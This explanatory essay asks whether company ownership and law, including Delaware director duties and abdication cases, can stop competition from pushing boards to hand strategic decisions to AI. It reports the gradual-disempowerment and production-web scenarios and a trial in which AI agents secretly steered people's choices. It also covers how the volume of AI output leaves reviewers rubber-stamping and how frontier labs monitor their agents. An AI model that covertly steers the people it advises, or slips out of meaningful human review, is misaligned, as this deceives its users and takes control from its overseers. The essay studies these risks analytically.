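# Can corporate governance structures resist competitive pressure to delegate control to AI?

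## Who controls a company, and what handing control to AI would mean

Corporate governance is the set of rules and arrangements that determine who runs a company, who can remove them and whose interests they must serve. The subject arose because the people who own large companies mostly do not run them. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) begins from this separation of ownership and control, which Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means first documented in 1932. Managers who run a business with other people's money may enrich themselves at its expense, work less hard than they could, or expand it beyond what is profitable, and much of corporate governance exists to restrain them.

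Some writers argue that competition will force companies to hand their biggest decisions to AI systems, whatever their managers prefer. Whether a company's ownership and governance can prevent that depends on who controls the company now and what they would have to hand over.

### Shareholders, directors and managers

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect directors, directors appoint and oversee managers, and managers run the business. Delaware law is a convenient example because the US state is a leading place for companies to incorporate, according to the practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023). Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the business or directs those who do. Its tasks include setting long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*.

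Shareholders own a company but have limited direct power over it. They vote on who sits on the board and on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or a new corporate charter. Only the board has the authority to manage the business, according to Open Casebook, an online law text, but shareholders can replace the directors. Elections normally take place every year, as the Delaware court noted in *Roven v. Cotter*, and under the Delaware Code the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director at any time without giving a reason. If the company staggers its directors' terms, shareholders normally need cause to remove one.

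Suppose a washing machine maker is deciding whether to close one of its five factories, which loses $20 million a year. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides any such decision into four steps. The head of manufacturing proposes closing the plant (initiation). The board approves the closure (ratification), though in a very large company it might leave the decision on a small plant to the chief executive. Managers then lay off the workers and sell the machines (implementation). A year later the board checks whether the closure saved as much as expected, and rewards or replaces the managers accordingly (monitoring).

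The board can reverse the closure while the factory can still be reopened. Shareholders cannot order the board to do this and can only elect directors who promise to, but the machines may be gone by the time they are elected.

Fama and Jensen's main claim is that organizations survive the separation of ownership and control by having different people propose and carry out decisions than approve them and judge the results. AI could undo this division of roles without any change to the organization chart. Birchall reports in *Bots in the boardroom* (2026) that directors already use AI to condense their board papers, practice for meetings and find questions to ask managers, and that many boards have no formal rules for this. If managers used a similar model to write a proposal, the same kind of system would be working on both the proposal and the board's review of it.

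### Degrees of delegation

Closing a factory is a strategic decision. Such decisions set a company's direction, including what it makes, where it invests, which companies it buys and how many people it employs. An AI system could play anything from a minor to a major part in deciding to close a factory.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Forecasts costs and demand for each plant when managers ask | Managers weigh the options and write the proposal; the board decides |
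| Proposal | Picks the plant and writes the case for closing it | The board approves, amends or refuses |
| Decision with a veto | Schedules the closure for a set date | Someone can stop it before then; if nobody objects, it goes ahead |
| Decision without review | Closes the plant in the normal course of running the company | People find out afterwards |

Engineers have long graded automation in this way. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. A more recent scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver steps in only when the system hits an obstacle or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can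 watch the system and pull an emergency switch, but cannot otherwise change what it does.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable system can still be required to ask before every action. If that is right, better AI does not by itself move a company down the table. Someone has to decide to allow that move, and the company's governance can in principle influence the decision.

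Delegating control here means letting an AI system settle a decision in practice, so that people no longer review it on its merits, even if someone still signs. A company has plainly done this if nobody reviews an AI's decision to close a site, but usually not if managers only ask the AI for a forecast. When the AI makes proposals or holds a veto, the board keeps control if it tests the figures and sometimes refuses, and gives it up if it approves whatever arrives. Minutes may not show which of these happened.

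### How control can move while the signature stays

Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, so humans will give final approval to board decisions for as long as that rule stands. (How far the law lets directors rely on a machine before they approve a decision is a separate matter.) Their approval is only weak evidence that they control the decision, because a person can have the right to decide without having effective control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

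In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose a project. With effort, each can learn enough to judge the options, and the superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If their aims overlap at all, a superior who has learned nothing does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate therefore makes the decision in effect with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose a board signs every decision but looks properly into only one proposal in five, and an AI system has a well-founded proposal 95% of the time. The system then in effect makes 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, of the decisions.

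The same model shows why a board might stop checking an AI system's proposals. Let *B* be the value to the superior of her own favorite project, and α the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favorite. Informing herself is then worth *B* × (1 − α*e*), before subtracting the effort it takes. This is 0.7*B* with a mediocre subordinate (*e* = 0.5, α = 0.6), but less than 0.15*B* with a well-informed one who mostly shares her aims (*e* = 0.95, α = 0.9). A board can therefore rubber-stamp the system's proposals without being lazy, because it gains less by checking them as the system gets better. Any remaining difference in aims then goes unexamined.

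Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates, who have their own careers and comforts to pursue. If an AI system's aims differed from those of its superiors, the cause would have to be something else, such as its training. But two of the conditions that they say shift real authority to subordinates, overload and urgency, fit AI well. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI produces so much output, so quickly, that human reviewers must either rubber-stamp it or pass the review to more AI.

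Experiments suggest that people often follow AI proposals, but not always. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, people's AI agents had secret instructions to favor one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so 86% overstates the agents' influence. In a trading game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 70.6% of the players who asked an AI adviser for an offer submitted it unchanged. The same players relied more on their own judgment when accepting or rejecting someone else's offer, a simpler choice with quicker feedback. A vote on closing a factory is also a yes-or-no choice, but it is complicated and its results take years to show.

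The effect was weaker with pensions. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees revised a pension portfolio after receiving either aggressive or conservative advice from an AI model. The difference between the two groups' final choices was about 37% of the difference between the two kinds of advice. None of these people were directors deciding the future of a company. Directors have more at stake and more help, which should make them more careful. But executives are twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI over themselves, according to a survey described in Peck's *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (2026).

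Handing some tasks to AI may not be a loss. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, expects that once a system outperforms human specialists at a task, directors will be able to do their duty by checking only that it still does. Nobody expects an accountant to redo a spreadsheet's sums by hand. That comparison holds for Fagan's example, tax software, where an answer is right or wrong. It is much weaker for the factory, where the board has to weigh profit against jobs, or this year against the next ten, and where there may be no agreed way to measure whether the system outperforms people. Fagan also accepts that companies keep managers because some changes can't be foreseen, and that machines cannot compute a company's whole range of decisions while that remains true.

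For review to be real, reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the human reviewers override. A board that votes to close a profitable factory because someone planted a false figure in its papers has little more than formal authority.

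### Automating work and buying software

Companies have automated work for two centuries without giving up control in this sense. The washing-machine company could put robots on every assembly line and still have its directors decide the fate of each plant, or it could keep every worker and let an AI system decide which plants survive. The same distinction applies to office work. The AI company Anthropic finds in its research on Claude Code, its programming agent, that people choose what to build and leave the agent to work out how. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between handing over work, review and decision-making, and find that the leading AI companies have gone least far in handing over decision-making. The number of tasks automated, or of jobs lost to AI, is therefore a poor measure of who is in control.

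Buying software is usually harmless too. A payroll program applies rules that the company chose and can change. But the vendor of a commercial AI model trains value judgments into it, and the customer can adjust the model's instructions but not its training. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines this difference. Park put 20 either-or business decisions to several models, including Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, which fits a model to values the developer chose. After the training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it good reason to. In a separate ranking task, the training also changed which groups the model put first.

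A board that lets such a model settle the factory question would be adopting somebody else's view of how to weigh workers' interests against shareholders', probably without knowing what that view is. A company that trains its own model avoids this problem. Directors who review the recommendation properly can also correct for a vendor's leanings, as they would for a consultant's.

### Two kinds of pressure, and slack

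The last condition for real review, a practical ability to refuse, depends on what refusing costs. Suppose an AI system recommends closing the plant and the board says no, so the $20 million loss continues. If the company earns $200 million a year, it can afford this, but its shareholders may still object. They can vote in other directors or sell their shares to a buyer who will close the plant. Capital-market pressure is this pressure from those who own, or could buy, a company's shares.

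Now suppose rivals have followed similar advice and cut their prices, and the company earns only $10 million. Keeping the plant open turns its profit into a loss, and even shareholders who love the factory cannot cover that loss forever. This is product-market pressure, which comes from rivals who sell better or cheaper products to the same customers. Economists have long seen it as the more basic of the two pressures. Fama's *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* describes competition from other firms as the force that disciplines a company. Fama and Jensen hold that the form of organization that survives is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs.

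Companies need different defenses against pressure from shareholders and pressure from customers. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore unhappy shareholders but cannot make customers buy a more expensive washing machine. In practice, the two pressures also reinforce each other, since a company that loses customers soon has unhappy shareholders.

Slack is directors' room to give up some profit without losing control of the company or putting it out of business. They have it only if the company has profit to spare and its owners cannot, or will not, punish them for giving it up. A company earning $200 million has profit to spare, but its directors have little slack if a hostile buyer can take it over next month.

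Whether a structure keeps decisions with people therefore depends on whether it creates slack and whether those who hold the slack use it for that purpose. The failings that Ma and Shleifer list, from self-dealing to needless expansion, are all other things that managers do with slack, and if executives trust AI as readily as Peck's survey suggests, some will use it to delegate sooner. Nearly all the evidence comes from older pressures, such as cost cutting and the arrival of robots, and it shows what protected managers did about wages, investment and jobs. That they would guard their own decisions in the same way is a further inference.

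## The argument that competition forces companies to delegate, and how far they have gone

A much fuller case that companies will delegate whatever their managers prefer comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, simply because AI would replace human work and judgment wherever it did the job better or more cheaply. Companies are one part of this, and the argument about them runs roughly as follows:

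1. AI systems come to make business decisions better, faster or more cheaply than people.
2. Human review of those decisions costs money and time.
3. Companies that keep the review fall behind companies that drop it.
4. Owners or rivals punish the companies that fall behind.
5. So control passes to AI systems, although nobody chose that outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues support these steps with economic reasoning but offer no data on companies that kept or dropped human review. They intend the argument to cover strategic decisions, since they include investment and resource allocation among the choices they say AI will make better than humans.

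### The production web

The idea is older than their paper. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagines software firms selling "management assistants" that study a company's cash flows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep human managers become less competitive, while the automated ones trade increasingly with each other and form what Critch calls a production web. Eventually, their directors cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander with an earlier version, the "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without humans.

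In one version of Critch's story, the software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. Both end the same way because competitive pressure works regardless of who takes which step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to hold back one member.

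On this view, a company whose charter protects human decisions falls behind its competitors, and a rule for the whole industry might work better than anything the company does alone. But this assumes that the company wants to catch up. It has to only if it would otherwise lose its owners or customers.

### Whether AI decides better

AI's ability to do paid work has risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and animation. Human reviewers judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began in October 2025, and the record reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a Chinese news brief. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and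 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer model with better coding, reasoning and vision.

Even the best models still fall short in many jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025) warns directors that a model may give no sign that it lacks the information to answer, and may base its answers on data that do not apply.

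Kulveit and colleagues can reply that they are describing where AI is heading, and the index supports them on that. But strategic decisions are harder to judge than an animation, which a client can assess on the day it arrives. It takes years to judge the closure of a factory, and even then nobody can compare the company with a version of it that kept the factory open. So it may be a long time before anyone knows whether AI makes better strategic decisions than people do.

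If AI's strategic decisions are no better than people's, rivals who delegate gain no advantage with customers, so competition for customers doesn't push other companies to follow. Investors may still press a board to delegate if they believe the decisions are better.

### Whether human review is a handicap

The simplest objection to premises 2 and 3 is that review can save more than it costs by catching errors. Let *p* be the chance that an AI system's recommendation is wrong, *q* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and *L* the cost of acting on a wrong one. Review then saves *p* × *q* × *L* per decision on average.

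Suppose the washing machine maker's AI system is wrong about one factory closure in ten, reviewers catch half of its mistakes, and a mistaken closure costs $40 million. Review saves 0.1 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $2 million, per decision. If a thorough review costs $300,000, it is a bargain. If the system improves until it is wrong only once in a hundred closures, the saving falls to $200,000 and the review no longer pays. (Delay, and good proposals that reviewers wrongly reject, would tip the balance sooner.)

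At that lower error rate, reviewing a decision that could lose $400 million would still save $2 million on average. Companies will therefore have reason to stop checking small decisions long before large ones, and strategic decisions are mostly large and rare. A company that earns $200 million a year is unlikely to fall behind because it spends $300,000 checking a decision to close a plant.

Refusing can be expensive, as with the plant that loses $20 million a year. A board that reviews everything and never refuses is at little disadvantage to its rivals, but it also has little control.

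Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that they expect AI to work too fast, on too large a scale and in too complex a way for people to oversee. If a rival's system resets prices and switches suppliers every day, a board that meets every two months cannot keep up by reviewing each change. Small decisions can also settle a large one before the board considers it. If an AI system moves a few orders each week from one factory to the others, that factory may have almost no work left by the time the board votes on closing it, and even directors who review the decision carefully will conclude that closing it makes sense.

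AI tools may not help directors work faster. Larcker and colleagues expect AI to lengthen directors' preparation by giving them far more to read and test before each meeting, although vendors promise that it will save them time.

Liability could reward companies that keep people involved. An executive at a fund-services firm told Birchall that a bot cannot be personally responsible in law. A human director therefore has to answer for the decision and has a reason to review it before signing. But a record of a cursory review may be enough to satisfy a court. Customers are probably a weaker influence in most industries. Some might prefer a company run by people, but someone buying a washing machine can't see whether a person or an AI decided where to build it.

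### Whether anyone punishes the laggards

Companies vary widely in how exposed they are to competition. A company with a strong brand or a patent can carry higher costs for years, while a maker of standard screws may lose its customers within months. A company that funds its own investment also depends less on new shareholders than one that must keep raising money. This matters because Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to move capital towards companies that use AI to grow without hiring.

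They answer that companies which resist will "eventually" lose out to those that do not. How much good resistance can do depends heavily on how long "eventually" is. If it means thirty years, a structure that holds out for twenty-nine would have done a lot of good. Evidence from product markets can help to settle how reliably rivals drive out companies with higher costs.

### Whether nobody chooses it

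A board or manager has to agree to each step toward delegating control to AI, but every board can make a sensible choice and still dislike the result. Suppose two washing machine makers each earn $100 million while both review their AI systems' decisions. If only one stops reviewing, it earns $120 million and the other earns $70 million. If both stop, prices fall, errors go uncaught and each earns $90 million. Each company earns more by stopping, whatever the other does, so both stop and each earns $10 million less than if both had kept reviewing.

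The numbers are invented, and different ones could change who loses. If both companies earned $110 million after dropping review, their owners would have no reason to regret it, but workers or others who wanted people in charge would lose out. An agreement between the companies would solve the owners' problem in the original example, but not the problem for workers and others in this one.

Large companies also show little public sign of worrying about such races. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Almost none acknowledged the risk of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, a risk that a panel of 272 experts had placed among the most severe. These findings are weak evidence about delegation, since a company can worry about a risk without saying so publicly, and the experts were thinking mainly of AI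 developers and states.

A more hopeful objection is that boards can take control back, since they can switch off an AI system more easily than they can dismiss a chief executive with a contract. Kulveit and colleagues describe how "anticipatory disinvestment" would make this harder, as companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. A manufacturer that has trained no planners for ten years may have nobody left who could run the factories or tell whether the AI system runs them well.

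### Which steps governance could break

| Step | Could a company's own governance break it? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI decides better | No. AI improves whoever owns the company. |
| 2. Review costs money and time | Slightly. A board can keep skilled reviewers, but it has to pay for them. |
| 3. Companies that keep review fall behind | Hardly. The company cannot stop its rivals from delegating. |
| 4a. Owners punish them | Yes. If shareholders cannot remove the directors or sell the company, they have little to punish with. |
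| 4b. Rivals punish them | No, although patient owners can bear losses for a while. |
| 5. Control passes without anyone choosing it | Partly. A company can reserve certain decisions for people, and require a board vote before AI takes over any of them. |

The clearest opening is therefore the owners' half of premise 4. Rules that reserve decisions for people are easy to write but may not last. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limiting AI means giving up something valuable, and that the more valuable it is, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They were writing about regulation, but a company's own rules look even more fragile, because the people who feel the pressure can often change them.

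### AI as an adviser in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. Outsiders cannot easily do this because companies' internal practices are largely hidden. But they can see how widely companies use AI and, in a few cases, what they use it for.

AI use among US companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to Census Bureau figures that Saeri and colleagues cite. The figure for all US businesses was 22%. These figures don't distinguish companies that use AI to draft emails from those that use it to plan acquisitions.

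Boards mainly use AI for advice. Birchall reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Executives and directors use the agent to plan agendas and analyze issues before meetings. At another company, a director asks AI to argue against every proposed acquisition, which could improve human review.

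Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. This is closer to real decision power than it may look, because if evenly split directors agree to follow the AI, its recommendation decides the matter even though it has no vote.

In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should keep as AI improves. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, so it has an interest in the subject. The figure also shows only that these boards are discussing the question, and they may go on to delegate more or less than before.

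### AI doing the work

AI companies have automated much more of their own work than most companies have, and they publish figures on it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks assigned by staff without human help. From March to October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over that period, so some of the increase may reflect better choices about which tasks to hand over.

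Success also varied with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

These figures measure work and give little evidence of who sets the direction. High-level planning made up only a small part of what OpenAI's agents did, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Staff OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If that continues, AI will influence what the company builds as well as doing the work.

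OpenAI's agents already produce more work than its researchers could read, which makes close review difficult. The Rundown AI reports that the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic measures how much of its own AI research and development work is done by AI. At the second-highest level of its scale, AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise, and at the highest level it works with no human involvement. In August 2026, 26% of the work had reached the second-highest level, up from less than 1% in February. None had reached the highest, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude models supplied some of the ratings behind these figures, which is a reason for caution.

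The same report describes how Anthropic supervises its agents, mostly with AI or other software. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. So AI already makes a vast number of small decisions that no person reviews. A typical one is probably a step in a programming task rather than a choice about the company's future, but Kulveit and colleagues had this kind of volume in mind.

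### AI with a vote or a business to run

AI systems still rarely hold formal decision power. In the clearest case Birchall describes, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a board seat and a vote in 2025. The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. A recruiter of directors told Birchall that other boards have given a bot a vote, but called this "very uncommon".

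SKAI is poor evidence for the competition argument. It has only one vote, and the human board members can outvote it. The fund also belongs to the state, so no outside shareholders could have demanded the appointment. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so a company incorporated there could not give an AI a similar seat.

Delegation has gone further in experiments with small businesses. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while staff from the testing company Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. A second trial later that year, with newer models and better tools, largely ended the losses.

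The model made most of that shop's business decisions by itself. But Anthropic was running a test that it could end at any time, and it could easily afford the losses, so no competitor had forced it to give up control. The 2025 models were also much weaker than those now on sale, so their mistakes are a poor guide to how a current model would do.

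## Shareholder primacy and the legal limits on what a board may delegate

Company law does only a little to push boards to delegate decisions to AI, and only a little to stop them. The push could be stronger if the law obliged directors to maximize profit, because a board that kept decisions for itself when AI could make more profitable ones might then be breaking the law. The restraint comes from legal limits on what directors may hand over to anyone else.

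Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the benefit of its shareholders. Courts can enforce it as a legal duty, but directors may also follow it because they believe in it, and companies can encourage it by paying executives in shares. The legal duty is probably the weakest of these three influences.

### When courts enforce the duty

The best-known case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Henry Ford's company was making large profits, but Ford stopped paying special dividends so that he could expand production and sell cheaper cars. He said he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the shares, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court declared that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and ordered the company to pay them about $19 million. But the judges refused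 to block the expansion, saying they were not business experts.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, ruled similarly in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The website Craigslist charged nothing for most of its advertisements. Its two controlling shareholders wanted to protect that culture even after their deaths, so they adopted a "poison pill", a takeover defense that limited what eBay could do with its 28% stake. The court struck the defense down because the directors of a for-profit company may not openly reject the aim of increasing its value for shareholders. The court did not order Craigslist to charge for advertisements, and eBay had not asked for that.

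A board that wants to keep people in charge should therefore be careful about its reasons. If the washing machine maker's directors record that they will review every AI proposal even if shareholders lose by it, they take a risk under *eBay*. They take almost none if they record that review catches expensive mistakes. (Directors of a benefit corporation have more freedom, because the law requires them to weigh other interests against profit.)

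The duty is strictest when a company is up for sale. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that once a company's breakup or sale is inevitable, directors must get shareholders the best price they can. Suppose two buyers want the washing machine maker, and one offers more because it plans to let an AI system run the factories. The directors could not accept the lower cash offer in order to keep people in charge.

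*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Ahern, 2026) compares how several other countries word the duty. British directors must promote the company's success for its shareholders while having regard to employees and others. Canadian directors may consider those other interests, and India's statute lists employees alongside shareholders. None of these duties plainly requires a board to adopt AI or to refuse it.

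### Why a board can decline to use AI

Except when a company is being sold, the business judgment rule protects most board decisions. Under this rule, courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. A shareholder who sues in Delaware has to show that one of those conditions was missing, not just that the decision lost money.

The closest case to a board refusing to use AI is about baseball. By the 1960s, the Chicago Cubs were the only one of the 20 major-league teams that did not play night games. Philip Wrigley, their president and majority owner, refused to install lights because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect of floodlights on the neighborhood. The team was losing money, and a minority shareholder sued to make it install them. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois appeals court dismissed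 the case, holding that directors did not have to follow the rest of their industry, even when their own company was doing badly.

By the same reasoning, a court would almost certainly not intervene if a board rejected an AI system's advice to close a factory losing $20 million a year. The directors could cite the cost of reopening it if demand recovered, or the effect on the remaining workers. The business judgment rule protects directors from lawsuits, but rivals can still take the company's customers.

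### The argument that ignoring AI breaches directors' duties

Some lawyers expect this protection to shrink. It covers only informed decisions, and Helleringer and Möslein (2025) argue in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* that directors who ignore AI may soon no longer count as informed. They reason that AI can find things in large bodies of data that people would miss, and that as it becomes cheaper, more accurate and more common, directors will find it harder to justify not using it. In their view, courts may then expect directors to compare their strategies with an AI system's predictions, and perhaps to use AI to correct their own biases. They call this the "AI judgment rule".

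They also limit the rule. Directors may weigh the cost of more information against its value. AI predicts well when there is plenty of relevant data and the future resembles the past, and poorly when neither is true. Even in hiring executives, they note, 70% of the variation in later performance remains unexplained. Their main business example is Coca-Cola's use of AI in marketing, where a company can run thousands of advertisements and soon see which ones worked. A manufacturer, by contrast, might close only one factory in ten years, which leaves little data for predicting how the next closure will turn out. The rule would therefore apply most weakly to many strategic decisions.

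Even the strictest duty to use AI would require a board only to consult it, not to obey it. A board that asks for a forecast, discusses it and rejects it has informed itself. Directors would also be unlikely to owe damages, because Delaware has since 1986 let companies put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have one.

Ahern, more tentatively, wonders whether refusing even to seek advice about AI could be bad enough to breach a director's duties, and thinks a claim of carelessness would be the most likely route. But she finds that lawsuits over the duty to act in a company's best interests are extremely rare, and that boards are well protected when they decide whether to adopt AI. The shareholder lawsuits over AI that she describes accuse companies of exaggerating their use of it. The advertising company AppLovin,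 for example, faces claims that it misled investors about what its AI had achieved.

A duty to consult AI could still lead directors to delegate decisions to it in practice. Suppose an AI system recommends closing a factory. If the directors keep it open and lose money, a shareholder's lawyer will quote the recommendation, whereas following it would have given them an excuse for any loss. A cautious director may go along with the system just to avoid blame. Helleringer and Möslein themselves cite studies in which people tended to rely entirely on AI advice, especially about numbers.

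### Beliefs and pay

Directors may feel bound by a stricter duty than any court would enforce. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought the American studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million, and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. By 2025 a large payment looked likely. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying it would make him look like a "pushover", and thought this would even breach a director's duty. This account comes from Will (2026), the Delaware judge in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.*, who ruled that Krafton had broken the contract by firing the studio's leaders and taking control from them. Kim is only one executive, but his view of his duty was much stricter than anything in *Dodge* or *eBay*.

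Directors who think this way could feel obliged to delegate as soon as AI looked more profitable, whatever their lawyers told them. Official guidance may strengthen that feeling. Ahern notes that, under the guidance to Britain's corporate governance code, boards should make sure management keeps up with technological change, and that South Africa's code encourages them to make strategic use of new technology. Neither document requires a company to let AI make decisions, but a director who resists doing so may start to feel negligent.

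Pay has a more direct effect, because large US companies pay their chief executives mostly in shares. A chief executive who holds $50 million in shares gains $5 million if the price rises 10% on news of a plan to hand more decisions to AI. A company's governance can weaken this incentive, because the board sets the chief executive's pay. The board could, for instance, require her to hold the shares for ten years, so that a brief rise in the price from enthusiasm about AI would be worth little to her.

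### What a board may not hand over

The Delaware Code requires directors to be natural persons and allows only directors to sit on board committees, so an AI system cannot serve on the board or its committees. The committee restriction matters because a board can delegate most of its powers to a committee. The section on officers has no natural-person requirement, so it does not expressly bar an AI system from serving as chief executive. But a system without legal personality could hardly sign an employment contract or answer for a breach of duty.

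Section 141(a) of the code puts the board in charge of managing the company, but allows the company's charter to give the board's powers to some other "person or persons". Here the code does not specify natural persons. A charter might therefore name another company, which might in turn let an AI system decide. It is far from certain that a court would accept this.

Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. Other companies can fill the remaining seats, but an AI system can't, because it is not a legal person. In 2015 Parliament approved a stricter rule that would require every director to be a natural person unless an exception applied, and left ministers to decide when it would start. The 2006 act also requires directors to exercise independent judgment. If a board habitually follows an outsider's instructions, the act treats that outsider as a "shadow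 director", who can owe duties to the company. The term can cover a founder who still directs the board after leaving it, but not an AI system.

A board made up entirely of people can still give away its authority, which Delaware courts call abdication. The leading case is *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). DSC Communications, a telecoms equipment maker, had promised its chief executive, James Donald, a large payment if he decided in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably with his work. A shareholder argued that the directors would be afraid to overrule him. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that directors may not sign agreements that largely remove their duty to use their own best judgment. But it found no abdication, because the contract made it expensive to overrule Donald but did not forbid it.

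That reasoning would probably protect a board that had become dependent on AI. If the washing machine maker had no human planners left, overruling its AI system would be expensive and risky, but the directors would still have the right to do it.

A later case concerned an agreement that did restrict directors. The investment bank Moelis & Company had promised its founder, Ken Moelis, that the board would get his approval before many kinds of decision. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Court of Chancery struck these terms down in 2024 because they limited the directors' judgment too much, but accepted that they would have been valid in the company's charter. Delaware's legislature soon passed section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024 and lets companies make such agreements with shareholders if the charter could lawfully contain the same terms, according to JD Supra's *Delaware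 Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*.

The new section did not apply to the Moelis case, which was already in court. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 ruling because the plaintiff, a pension fund, had sued too late. The court did not decide whether the agreement had limited the board too much. Stark (2026) reports in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case* that the court held such terms to be at most "voidable", not "void". They therefore stand unless someone challenges them in time.

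Founders and investors could use Section 122(18) either to limit a company's delegation to AI or to require it. A founder could use it to stop the company from closing any plant until a named person had approved the closure. An investor could ask the company to promise to follow an AI system's investment plans. Whether that promise would count as abdication is less clear than it was before 2024, and a shareholder who objected would have to sue promptly.

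### Boards that approve whatever the AI proposes

A board can also keep all its legal rights and never use them. Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, asks how German and Delaware law would treat directors who rely on AI to predict the future. Some cases are easy. Directors may put a well-defined question to a chatbot, as they might search the web. If they commit to following whatever an AI system recommends, they have abdicated, just as if they had made that promise to a person. This holds even if the system is more capable than they are, because the shareholders did not elect it.

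Most boards will fall somewhere between these cases, and Langenbucher thinks the ban on abdication is too crude to deal with them. An AI forecast is usually one element in a decision. Directors who understand that it may be wrong can allow for that, even if nobody can explain how the system produced it. Langenbucher therefore proposes that courts examine a decision more closely the more the board relied on help and the less freedom the law gave it.

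| Type of decision | Directors mostly rely on themselves | Directors rely heavily on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment, such as closing a plant | Light review | Closer review |
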